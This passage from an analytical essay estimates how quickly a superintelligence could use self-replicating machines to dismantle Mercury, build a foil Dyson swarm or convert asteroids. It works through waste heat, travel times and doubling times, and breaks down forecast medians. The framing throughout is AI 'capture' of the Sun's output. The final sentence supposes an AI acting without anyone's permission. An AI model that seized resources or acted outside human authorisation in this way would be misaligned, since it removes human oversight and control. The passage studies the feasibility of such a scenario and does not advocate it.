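The figures for Mercury's orbit are optimistic, because hot panels are less efficient and the plastic would not survive there. But a panel made for space could be lighter. About three quarters of the energy used to make Binder's panel goes into plastic sheets and moisture barriers, which mostly protect it from weather and handling.

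The machinery affects doubling time more than the panel does. At 1 AU, a replicator with a kilogram of machinery per square metre could double in about two and a half days. With 100 grams, it could double in eight hours. To double every hour, it would have to make the panel and the machinery with less than 1.8 megajoules per square metre. Binder's panel alone would take 1.2 megajoules per square metre even if every process reached its thermodynamic minimum. So the one-hour doubling time that Yudkowsky and Soares use would be very hard to sustain on direct sunlight at the Earth's distance.

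Mirrors could make up for weak sunlight. In the mailing-list discussion *SPACE*, Leitl (1999) pointed out that metal foil a tenth of a micron thick would reflect about 95 per cent of light. Six or seven square metres of aluminium foil that thin would weigh less than two grams and take about 0.14 megajoules to make. In the asteroid belt, that much foil could make sunlight on a panel as strong as it is at 1 AU. Energy payback therefore favours doubling times of hours to days over minutes, but it does not rule out fast replication in space.

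### The heat from taking Mercury apart

On the same mailing list, Robert Bradbury made one of the few claims that machines could dismantle a whole planet within days. He wrote that dismantling Mercury and harvesting the Sun's entire output would take about 11 days, using collectors that weighed a kilogram per square metre. He thought everything else except Jupiter and Saturn would then take about 12 years.

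In *SPACE*, Bradbury (1999) described the same feedback loop of solar collectors and launchers that Armstrong and Sandberg later used. He named two limits on its speed, the thickness of the collectors and the time needed to move them to the far side of the Sun, and conceded that cooling might be a third. Leitl replied that cooling was the real bottleneck, since nanotechnology did not change how much power a planet's surface could tolerate.

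Leitl asked for figures. The calculation takes four steps:

1. **The work.** Pulling all of Mercury's material apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, as Armstrong and Sandberg note.
2. **The waste.** If 90 per cent of the energy does useful work, the other 10 per cent becomes heat. That comes to one ninth of the useful work, or 2 × 10²⁹ joules.
3. **The cooling.** A perfectly black surface at temperature *T* radiates 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × *T*⁴ watts per square metre. At 1,000 K (about 730°C) that is 56,700 watts. Mercury's surface covers 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres, so the whole planet radiates about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts.
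4. **The time.** Dividing the waste by the cooling gives 4.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,500 years.

The real figure would be about 2,500 years, because the planet shrinks as it loses material and has less surface to radiate heat from. Neither figure accounts for the heat from refining.

To finish in 30 days, the machines could release only as much heat as the surface can radiate in that time, 1.1 × 10²⁵ joules, or about six millionths of the useful work. The launchers, power receivers and everything else on the planet would therefore have to be 99.9994 per cent efficient. Armstrong and Sandberg say superconducting launchers could in theory approach 100 per cent, but they assume only 50 per cent when they plan the launch of probes to other galaxies.

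Doubling the machinery's absolute temperature would multiply the heat it radiates by sixteen. The surface area is the same throughout the table.

| Efficiency | 1,000 K | 2,000 K | 3,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13,000 years | 840 years | 170 years |
| 90% | 1,500 years | 90 years | 18 years |
| 99% | 140 years | 8½ years | 20 months |
| 99.99% | 16 months | 1 month | 6 days |

thequantummilkman puts the melting points of Mercury's main materials at around 2,000 K and their boiling points at no more than about 3,000 K. Even the material with the highest melting point, a compound of tantalum, hafnium and carbon, melts at about 4,000 K. The last column therefore describes launchers working on a planet that has melted and begun to boil.

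### weverka's objection and Sandberg's reply

Years later, a commenter called weverka objected on a web forum that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan broke the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors and lenses can't make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface. If they could, they could heat an object until it was hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two would produce free energy. The commenter calculated that at most 10¹⁵ watts could reach Mercury, while the plan called for about 10²⁴.

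In the calculation, weverka mistakenly took the Sun to be half a million times as wide as Mercury, but it is about 285 times as wide. Mirrors could deliver up to about 5 × 10²¹ watts, which is still 1/200 of what the plan needs.

A bigger problem is that the rule applies only to mirrors, lenses and other ways of concentrating heat without doing work. A solar panel turns part of the sunlight into electricity and releases the rest as heat at the panel. Machines can then send the electricity from a huge area of panels to one small place without breaking any physical law. One participant gave the example of a computer chip, which handles far more power per square centimetre than sunlight delivers to the ground. Sandberg replied that the plan relied on solar cells, with electricity or microwave beams to carry the power, and that the conversions would not reduce the power by orders of magnitude.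 The misunderstanding was natural because the preprint mentions large mirrors, but it also says that equipment at the focus would turn the light into useful work.

weverka's objection about melting was much better. The power would reach Mercury, and whatever the machines did not use for lifting would heat the surface. If the machines received 10²⁴ watts and wasted a tenth of it, the planet would have to reach about 12,000 K to radiate the heat away, which is twice as hot as the Sun's surface. So the plan is consistent with the laws of thermodynamics, but its machines would not survive the last few years of the schedule.

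Sandberg accepted that waste heat was a significant problem and could slow mining that was too concentrated. He had come to prefer spreading mines across many asteroids and making the collectors from very thin foil. He wrote that foil would let him leave Mercury alone and use only the biggest asteroids.

### Ways to cool a planet

Radiators can be placed in space instead of on the ground. *Slysh haloes* (2026), a paper about detecting the waste heat of alien computers, notes that the mass of a thin-film radiator depends only on how much power it sheds and at what temperature. Dismantling Mercury in a month at 90 per cent efficiency would produce 7.7 × 10²² watts of heat. At 1,000 K, a film radiating from both sides would need about 9,000 times Mercury's surface area. Even at a kilogram per square metre, its mass would be only about two millionths of Mercury's.

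Getting the heat to the radiators is harder, because they would have to be spread over a region far larger than Mercury to avoid heating one another. If each kilogram of coolant carried half a megajoule, about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ kilograms would have to flow out and back every second, which is more than the mass of material leaving Mercury each second. Raising a kilogram of coolant that far takes about nine megajoules. The machinery could recover most of this energy as the coolant came back down, but if it lost more than about 6 per cent as heat, the cooling system would produce more heat than it removed.

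Bradbury suggested growing radiators on tall diamond stalks, and thequantummilkman suggested hanging them from rings that orbit the planet. Nobody has calculated whether either design could carry enough coolant.

Digging pits would not help much either, because most of the heat that leaves one wall of a pit lands on another. The radiating surface grows only if the pieces move apart, and separating them uses most of the energy before the surface has grown much. Splitting Mercury into a thousand equal pieces and separating them takes 99 per cent of the energy needed to dismantle it completely, but increases the total surface only tenfold.

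Storing the heat inside the planet would not work either. By thequantummilkman's figures, heat would travel only about 25 metres through rock in a decade. Even if machines could spread it evenly, the Sun's full output would melt the whole planet within hours.

The launched rock could carry away some of the heat. At 90 per cent efficiency, lifting Mercury's material would produce an average of 0.6 megajoules of heat per kilogram. With the heat capacity that thequantummilkman uses, that would warm each kilogram by about 1,200 K, too much for most machinery. A launcher that lost only 3 per cent would warm it by about 340 K, which cool rock from near the surface could absorb. The machines would then need to be 97 per cent efficient instead of 99.9994 per cent, a considerably weaker limit. But Leitl was unsure how much heat launchers could remove this way, since their coils would also get very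 hot. Much of the deeper material is already above 1,000 K, and part of the core is molten, so it could absorb little extra heat.

### Lighter collectors and smaller bodies

Sandberg's foil avoids most of the heat problem because it needs so little material. Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits, and the push can hold up a light enough sheet against the Sun's gravity. The *Dyson Sphere FAQ* gives the required density as about 0.78 grams per square metre. The same density works at any distance from the Sun, since sunlight and gravity weaken at the same rate. A complete bubble of foil at 1 AU would weigh 2.2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, about as much as the asteroid Pallas.

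*Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) gives nearly the same figures as the minimum for a swarm, because sunlight would blow anything lighter away. The minimum mass is proportional to the square of the distance from the Sun, so a swarm at Mercury's distance would need 3.3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, or one ten-thousandth of Mercury's mass. At 90 per cent efficiency and 1,000 K, launching that much from Mercury would take about three months instead of 1,500 years, even if all the waste heat had to leave through the surface.

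Even if collectors had to be 10 microns thick, a film with the density of rock surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh only about half as much as the asteroid belt. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) sets 10 microns as the absolute minimum, and argues that an absorber must be at least a few wavelengths of light thick. That limit seems too strict, since Binder's half-micron layers would absorb about 99 per cent of the light they can use.

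Thin sheets also have to stay in place. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that slightly cone-shaped reflectors can keep facing the right way without active control, and suggests stacking their orbits in parallel to reduce collisions. A working swarm would need equipment to turn light into useful power, which would make it heavier than bare foil.

Small bodies are easier to take apart because they have so little gravity. As thequantummilkman points out, the work of dismantling a body rises with the fifth power of its radius, while its radiating surface rises only with the square. The cooling time therefore rises with the cube. The table assumes 90 per cent efficiency and a surface at 1,000 K:

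| Body | Work per kilogram | Time to radiate the waste heat | Warming if the rock carries it instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 5.5 MJ | 1,500 years | 1,200 K |
| The Moon | 1.7 MJ | 200 years | 380 K |
| Ceres | 80 kJ | 20 months | 18 K |
| Pallas | 32 kJ | 6 months | 7 K |
| Asteroid 1 km across | 0.1 J | under a second | practically none |

On small asteroids, nearly all the heat comes from refining and manufacturing. If these processes released 100 megajoules per kilogram, a kilometre-wide asteroid would take 18 years to radiate the heat from its surface at 1,000 K. But the machines could throw the rock gently into space and refine it there. If each machine used only the light falling on its own collector, it could radiate the heat from the same area. A thin black sheet at 1 AU settles at about 60°C, and adding more sheets does not change this as long as they do not shade or heat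 one another.

Converting that asteroid in a month would take a square of panels about 340 kilometres on a side at 1 AU. With Binder's film, the panels would use about 1 per cent of the asteroid's mass.

The heat limit strongly suggests that a planet couldn't be dismantled within weeks, but it does little to rule out converting asteroids quickly. Sandberg's FAQ still estimates that self-replicating machinery would need a few years to convert the asteroid belt and small moons into habitats, and 10 to 1,000 times longer for larger planets.

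### Digging from the outside in

Replicators on a solid body can mine rock only where they touch it. At first this hardly matters, because each new machine can move to an empty patch. Once the machines cover the surface, further growth requires digging deeper, and the number of machines at the rock face stops doubling.

On Mercury this would happen well before the machinery had consumed the planet. A one-kilogram seed would need about 78 doublings to match Mercury's mass. After about 58, the machinery would be enough to cover the surface to a depth of one metre. The remaining 20 doublings would convert nearly all the rock.

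From then on, the time depends on how fast the machines dig:

**time to reach the centre = radius ÷ digging speed**

If machines dug down from the whole surface at a metre an hour, they would reach the centre of a kilometre-wide asteroid in three weeks and the centre of Mercury in 280 years. To finish Mercury in a month, they would have to remove rock across the entire planet at nearly a metre a second. Lifting that rock off the planet would take an average of about nine gigawatts for each square metre of the original surface, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

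Tunnels would let the machines work on more rock at once, but energy would still have to come in through the surface, and rock and heat would have to go out through it. Even if the machines used all the sunlight that falls on Mercury with perfect efficiency, the job would take about 340,000 years, so nearly all the power would have to come from collectors in space.

Asteroids are easier to reshape. Leitl suggested moving material to the edge of an asteroid, which would flatten it and give the machines more surface without launching anything. The machines could break a small asteroid into loose pieces, surround each one, and keep doubling in number until the rock was almost used up.

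A foil swarm would also avoid most of the digging. Its mass of 3.3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms equals that of a layer of Mercury's surface about 150 metres deep, which the digging front, advancing a metre an hour, would remove in six days. If the foil had to be aluminium, the layer would be about two kilometres deep, because Mercury's crust is only about 7 per cent aluminium. Removing it would take three months and produce a lot of unwanted rock.

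### Getting there

The European and Japanese spacecraft BepiColombo entered orbit around Mercury on 21 November 2026 after an eight-year journey (ESA, *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*). A spacecraft speeds up as it falls towards the Sun and has to lose that speed before Mercury's weak gravity can hold it (Greenwood, 2026, *Spacecraft reaches Mercury after eight-year, 6-billion-mile journey*). BepiColombo flew past Earth once, Venus twice and Mercury six times on the way, which saved fuel but took years.

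A replicator seed could take a more direct route. The minimum-energy path between two circular orbits is half of an ellipse that touches both, and following it to Mercury takes about three and a half months. The difficulty is the large change of speed required. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) gives 12.6 kilometres per second for entering orbit around Mercury, compared with 2.8 for Mars. With a good hydrogen-oxygen rocket, a one-kilogram seed would need about 15 kilograms of fuel for this, plus tanks and engines. Needing that much fuel per kilogram would make a big scientific mission expensive, but it would matter little for a tiny seed. Launch windows come about three times a year, so the seed might have to wait up to four months before leaving.

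The table compares these minimum-energy paths with straight flights at 100 kilometres per second. The ranges depend on where the target is in its orbit, and the near-Earth asteroid in this example is 0.1 AU away.

| Destination | Minimum-energy path | At 100 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 5 days | about 1 hour |
| Near-Earth asteroid | about 6 months | 2 days |
| Mercury | 3½ months | 11 to 24 days |
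| Middle of the asteroid belt | 15 months | 4 to 9 weeks |

Chemical rockets cannot reach 100 kilometres per second with any useful load, but very light solar sails might. *Ultrafast transfer of low-mass payloads to Mars and beyond* (2023) calculates that a sail made of aerographite, an extremely light carbon foam, could reach Mars in 26 days and leave the solar system at 109 to 148 kilometres per second. It would carry very little and would pass Mars at 65 kilometres per second. A seed would have to stop at its target, with no equipment there to slow it down. At 100 kilometres per second, each kilogram carries five gigajoules of kinetic energy, more than a tonne of TNT releases. The right-hand column therefore depends on a brake that nobody has designed, though a superintelligence might invent one.

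Collectors also need time to travel around the Sun. Mercury completes an orbit in 88 days, so a collector moving at the same speed needs 44 days to get halfway round. Bradbury's machines would have had to cover that distance in less than 11 days, at over 190 kilometres per second.

A complete swarm of foil made in the asteroid belt would use about two thirds of the belt's mass if it stayed there, because a sphere that far from the Sun is so large. Moving the foil in to 1 AU would reduce the mass needed to about 9 per cent of the belt, but the trip would take over a year on a minimum-energy path.

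### What could fit into weeks

The times below start when a working one-kilogram seed leaves Earth. They assume that the machines never break down, rock supplies everything they need, and each square metre of panel needs at most a kilogram of other machinery. The fast column also assumes a spacecraft that can travel at 100 kilometres per second and stop.

| End point | With the fast spacecraft | On a minimum-energy path |
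|---|---|---|
| First copy on the Moon | 2 to 3 days | about a week |
| Near-Earth asteroid 1 km across, fully converted | 2 weeks to 3 months | 6 to 9 months |
| First copy on Mercury | about 11 days | 3½ months |
| Foil swarm that catches 1% of the Sun's light | about 6 weeks | 4 to 5 months |
| Foil swarm that catches most of the Sun's light | about 3 months | 5 to 6 months |
| All of Mercury | decades to millennia | decades to millennia |

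The shortest time for the asteroid requires machinery that weighs only 100 grams per square metre of panel, so that it doubles every eight hours. The swarm figures use the doubling time of about nine hours that sunlight at Mercury's orbit would allow, plus the time the foil needs to spread out. At 10 kilometres per second, the foil for the 1 per cent swarm would take about two weeks to spread out. The figures also depend on the assumption that departing rock carries away part of the heat from Mercury.

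Physical limits would therefore allow a superintelligence to start replication on the Moon within a week of launch, and perhaps to convert a small nearby asteroid within a few weeks. Catching most of the Sun's light would take months even with perfect machines. Taking Mercury apart within weeks would require either almost no waste heat or a cooling system far beyond anything Bradbury, Sandberg or their critics have worked out.

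## How much of the spread in estimates nanotechnology explains

Bradbury thought machines could dismantle Mercury in about 11 days, while Stone allowed up to 60 years for a Dyson swarm. Nanotechnology accounts for part of that gap, but so do development, travel and the choice of conventional machinery to compare it with. To separate these, it helps to write capture time as a sum and change one part at a time:

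**capture time = development + seed building + travel + (number of doublings × doubling time)**

The example task is to make the lightest possible foil swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, which would weigh about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms. Building it from a 100-tonne seed takes 48 doublings. Waste heat would delay this task much less than it would delay dismantling Mercury, so the completion time does depend on the doubling time. The times below leave out the weeks the foil would need to spread around the Sun.

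### Doubling once a year with present methods

The slowest-growing economy that makes a reasonable comparison is one in which robots do all the work but use today's factory methods. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, who designed the short-lived solar panel, estimated how fast such an economy could grow.

Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Other government tables show how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann uses all these tables to calculate the fastest rate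 at which the whole system can grow if it puts all its output into making more of itself.

Suppose, for example, that an economy produces only steel and machines, and that nothing wears out. One machine can make a tonne of steel a year. Building a new machine takes a tonne of steel and half a year's work by an existing machine. Each new machine therefore takes one and a half machine-years of work, so the stock of machines can grow at a rate of 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67 a year, and double in just over a year. To grow this fast, the economy must keep two thirds of its machines making steel and one third making machines.

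Binder did the same calculation for 398 American industries, using data from 2017. He assumed that robots costing $30,000 each and AI running in data centres replace human workers, and that there is no other new technology. Each row of the table adds one assumption to those above it. Factories in the middle column run day and night but stop for maintenance, while those in the last column never stop.

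| Assumption | Doubling time with normal stoppages | Doubling time with no stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 10½ months | 6½ months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
| New equipment and buildings take time to finish | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

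The last row wouldn't apply to a superintelligence in space, which would have no households to supply. The result doesn't depend much on the price of robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise from ten and a half months to about a year and a half.

Harder mining would matter even less. Binder found that if mines for iron, gold and similar ores needed twenty times as much equipment, the doubling time would rise only from 10.5 to 13 months. This is somewhat encouraging for conventional machines on an asteroid, but his tables describe a country with rich ores, air, water and fossil fuels. Switching the American economy to solar power and batteries would by itself lengthen the doubling time to about 18 months. Machines in constant sunlight would need fewer batteries, but they would need substitutes for many other things the Earth provides.

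A NASA study in the early 1980s reached a similar figure for a proposed factory on the Moon, which would weigh 100 tonnes and take a year to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle compare this design with others and suggest that, without nanoscale manufacturing, replicators a metre or more across would take months or years to copy themselves.

One year per doubling is therefore a sensible baseline for present methods, but it is a calculation of what machines could do. Grilo (2026), in a post sharing the podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

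The Earth's economy could not start growing at this rate immediately because it has the wrong mix of industries, like a steel-and-machine economy with too few steelmaking machines. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output, but would make up 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates that energy production would take four to five years to double the first time, and about half as long the second time.

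This delay counts as part of seed building in the sum above. A 100-tonne seed is tiny compared with existing industry, so a superintelligence probably would not have to wait for the economy to change before building one. It might have to wait for a million-tonne seed, since sending one to Mercury would take about 15 million tonnes of fuel, at 15 kilograms of fuel per kilogram of payload.

### Doubling in months or weeks without nanotechnology

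Present methods suit an economy in which workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how fast a robot economy could grow if it chose better methods from those that people have already used. He considers several changes:

- closing the offices and dropping the services that exist only for human workers
- managing every factory more like the best ones
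- building cheaper machines that wear out sooner
- using more robot labour and less specialised equipment
- returning to older methods where they need less equipment

The last change is to return to older production methods. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel, so the old mill can be the better choice when robots are cheap. Together, the changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

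*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also arrives at months, by considering how quickly robots that work around the clock could pay for more robots.

Construction delays make further gains harder, because an economy that doubles in weeks has to build quickly as well as produce a lot. Binder models the delay with the same equation that describes the lag in Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm. If every new machine takes three months to install, machinery that would otherwise double in a year would double in 14 months. Machinery that would otherwise double in three weeks would take two months, nearly three times as long.

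Making the machines smaller can help with both. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighing about 50 kilograms and full of robot arms and machine tools. In a comment on Binder's work, its designer explains that a full-sized, human-staffed machine shop would take about a year to copy itself. Running it around the clock and using shorter-lived equipment would help, but the largest gain came from making everything five times smaller, because most processes would then run five times faster. The resulting doubling time was about five weeks.

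The designer says that ovens and electric motors do not follow this scaling rule, and acknowledges that tiny products might not be useful. To solve the size problem, the small machines would first multiply and then build larger ones. Much of the argument for fast nanofactories rests on the same rule, so some of their speed advantage is available without placing individual atoms.

Binder's redesigned solar power system has an even shorter doubling time of between 9 and 23 days, but that is only the limit set by the energy supply. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also calculates that if energy became free and other production stayed much as it is, the doubling time would fall only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools, steel and other equipment would then limit growth.

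A doubling time of two to four weeks is therefore plausible for conventional technology, but nobody has shown that a complete industry could achieve it. Doing so would require redesigning most of the other equipment as thoroughly as Binder redesigned the solar panel. That may be possible, since the doubling time would be about 20 days even with present methods if machine-tool production were the only constraint.

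### The same task with different machines

The next table applies these doubling times to the 48-doubling task. The last column adds 18 months for everything else: twelve for development, one for building the seed, and five for waiting for a launch window and flying to Mercury. These round numbers are illustrative and stay the same in every row so that only the doubling time changes.

| Machinery | Doubling time | 48 doublings | Capture time |
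|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 1 year | 48 years | 49½ years |
| Best existing and older methods | 6 months | 24 years | 25½ years |
| Miniature machine shops | 5 weeks | 4.6 years | 6 years |
| Redesigned conventional industry | 4 weeks | 3.7 years | 5 years |
| Redesigned conventional industry | 2 weeks | 22 months | 3.3 years |
| Nanotechnology | 3 days | 5 months | 23 months |
| Nanotechnology | 1 day | 7 weeks | 20 months |
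| Nanotechnology | 1 hour | 2 days | 18 months |

Nanotechnology that doubles in three days would replicate about 120 times faster than conventional robots that double in a year, but only five to nine times faster than robots that double in two to four weeks. So even if two forecasters agree completely about what nanotechnology can do, one who expects conventional robots to copy themselves once a year should think it matters much more than one who expects them to do so every two weeks.

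Some of the existing disagreement can be explained without nanotechnology. Stone's range of 20 to 60 years implies doublings every four to 13 months, close to the range Binder gets from existing methods. Kokotajlo's one-month doublings are only a little faster than those of the miniature machine shops.

The exact boundary between conventional industry and nanotechnology is also hard to draw. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for weekly doublings and treats self-copying robots and atomically precise manufacturing as separate phases of growth. At one doubling a week, the task would take 11 months. Forecasters could attribute that speed to very good robots or to early nanotechnology, and their choice would change how much of the gap nanotechnology seems to explain, even though the forecast is the same.

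### When development and travel take over

Cutting the doubling time from a year to a day makes replication 365 times faster but the whole project only 30 times faster, as the last two columns of the table show. With one-day doublings, replication takes less than a tenth of the total time, so a superintelligence would save more time by shortening development and travel than by building faster replicators.

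The next table shows what would happen if development, seed building and travel took only two weeks in total. This is an extreme assumption, because the fastest journey to Mercury considered earlier would take 11 of those 14 days.

| Doubling time | Capture time with 18 months for everything else | Capture time with 2 weeks for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49½ years | 48 years |
| 2 weeks | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
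| 1 day | 20 months | 9 weeks |
| 1 hour | 18 months | 16 days |

Capture time falls to weeks only when machines double in a day or less and development and travel are also extremely fast. If the machines double once a year, fast development saves only 17 months out of nearly 50 years. Nanotechnology alone shortens the time a lot, but capture still takes more than a year and a half.

Nanotechnology's share of the gap between weeks and decades therefore depends on the order of the calculation. Cutting capture time from 49½ years to nine weeks is a reduction by a factor of about 290. If nanotechnology is counted first, it accounts for a factor of 30, and faster development and travel account for the rest. If faster development and travel are counted first, nanotechnology accounts for a factor of about 280.

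A fair compromise is to average the two orders on a logarithmic scale, which measures each change by how many times shorter it makes the project. Nanotechnology then explains about 80 per cent of the gap if the alternative is one-year doublings, and about 50 per cent if it is two-week doublings. These percentages depend on the example, but the difference between them shows how much the baseline matters.

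Nobody seems to have published a formal breakdown of this kind, though this is based only on a short search of the web and research papers. Such a gap would fit Epoch AI's complaint that hardly anyone studies how difficult particular technologies are.

Holding development time fixed also favours nanotechnology, because conventional robots are much closer to existing machines and a superintelligence would probably have them working sooner. Daily doublings save about 20 months of replication compared with two-week doublings, so nanotechnology would save no time overall if it took 20 months longer to develop. The break-even delay is three and a half years compared with four-week doublings, and nearly 48 years compared with one-year doublings.

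A superintelligence could send conventional machines first and switch to nanotechnology once that was ready. Nanotechnology would then save time only on the remaining doublings.

### A forecaster who changes their mind

Forecasters often summarise their views as a median, the time by which they think capture is as likely as not to have happened. Forecasters who disagree only about nanotechnology can seem, from their medians, to disagree about everything.

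A hypothetical forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence would have fast nanotechnology, and expects machines that double about once a year if it does not. After reading about new laboratory results, the forecaster raises that chance to 60 per cent and changes nothing else. The figures in the second and third columns below are invented, but their midpoints roughly match the capture times above. The last two columns combine them. For example, the chance of capture within two years is at first 20 per cent of 50 per cent, or 10 per cent.

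| Capture within | If nanotechnology is available | If it is not | Forecast at 20% | Forecast at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 10% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| 2 years | 50% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 years | 90% | 0% | 18% | 54% |
| 20 years | 100% | 5% | 24% | 62% |
| 50 years | 100% | 50% | 60% | 80% |

The median falls from about 40 years to between four and five, but the chance of capture within three months rises only from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Even complete certainty about nanotechnology would raise that chance only to 1 per cent, because the forecaster expects development and travel to take longer than three months.

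The forecaster would have to change the second column to give capture within three months even a 10 per cent chance. With nanotechnology at 60 per cent, the 1 per cent at the top of that column would have to rise to about 17 per cent. News about much faster development could justify that increase, but news about faster molecular machines would do little to support it.

The median moves so far because the forecast has two clusters, one of a few years and one of several decades, with little in between. Once the probability of nanotechnology passes 50 per cent, the median jumps from the slow cluster to the fast one. Most of the jump happens close to that point, as the median would be about 23 years at 45 per cent and about six years at 55 per cent. Two people with nearly the same views can therefore publish very different medians.

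The jump almost disappears if the forecaster expects redesigned conventional industry instead. Suppose the chance of capture without nanotechnology is 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within five. Raising the probability of nanotechnology from 20 to 60 per cent then lowers the median only from about four years to about three.

### Other reasons why estimates differ

Some of the spread comes from things other than the machines, such as the chosen end point, which matters mainly when doublings are slow. A swarm that catches 1 per cent of the Sun's light needs six to seven fewer doublings than a complete one, which saves nearly seven years at one doubling a year but only a week at one a day. The starting date can matter more. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra expects AI systems that can sustain themselves without people fairly soon, while the journalist Timothy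 B. Lee thinks they may never exist, so their forecasts would differ greatly if both counted from today. Regulation and slow adoption could also delay the growth of industry on Earth. Binder thinks slow adoption would add a few years at most, which is little compared with the uncertainty over whether AI able to do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also doubts that regulation could stop the growth for good, because every country would have to maintain it. But a delay of a few years would be many times longer than a capture that took weeks, unless the superintelligence could act without anyone's permission.
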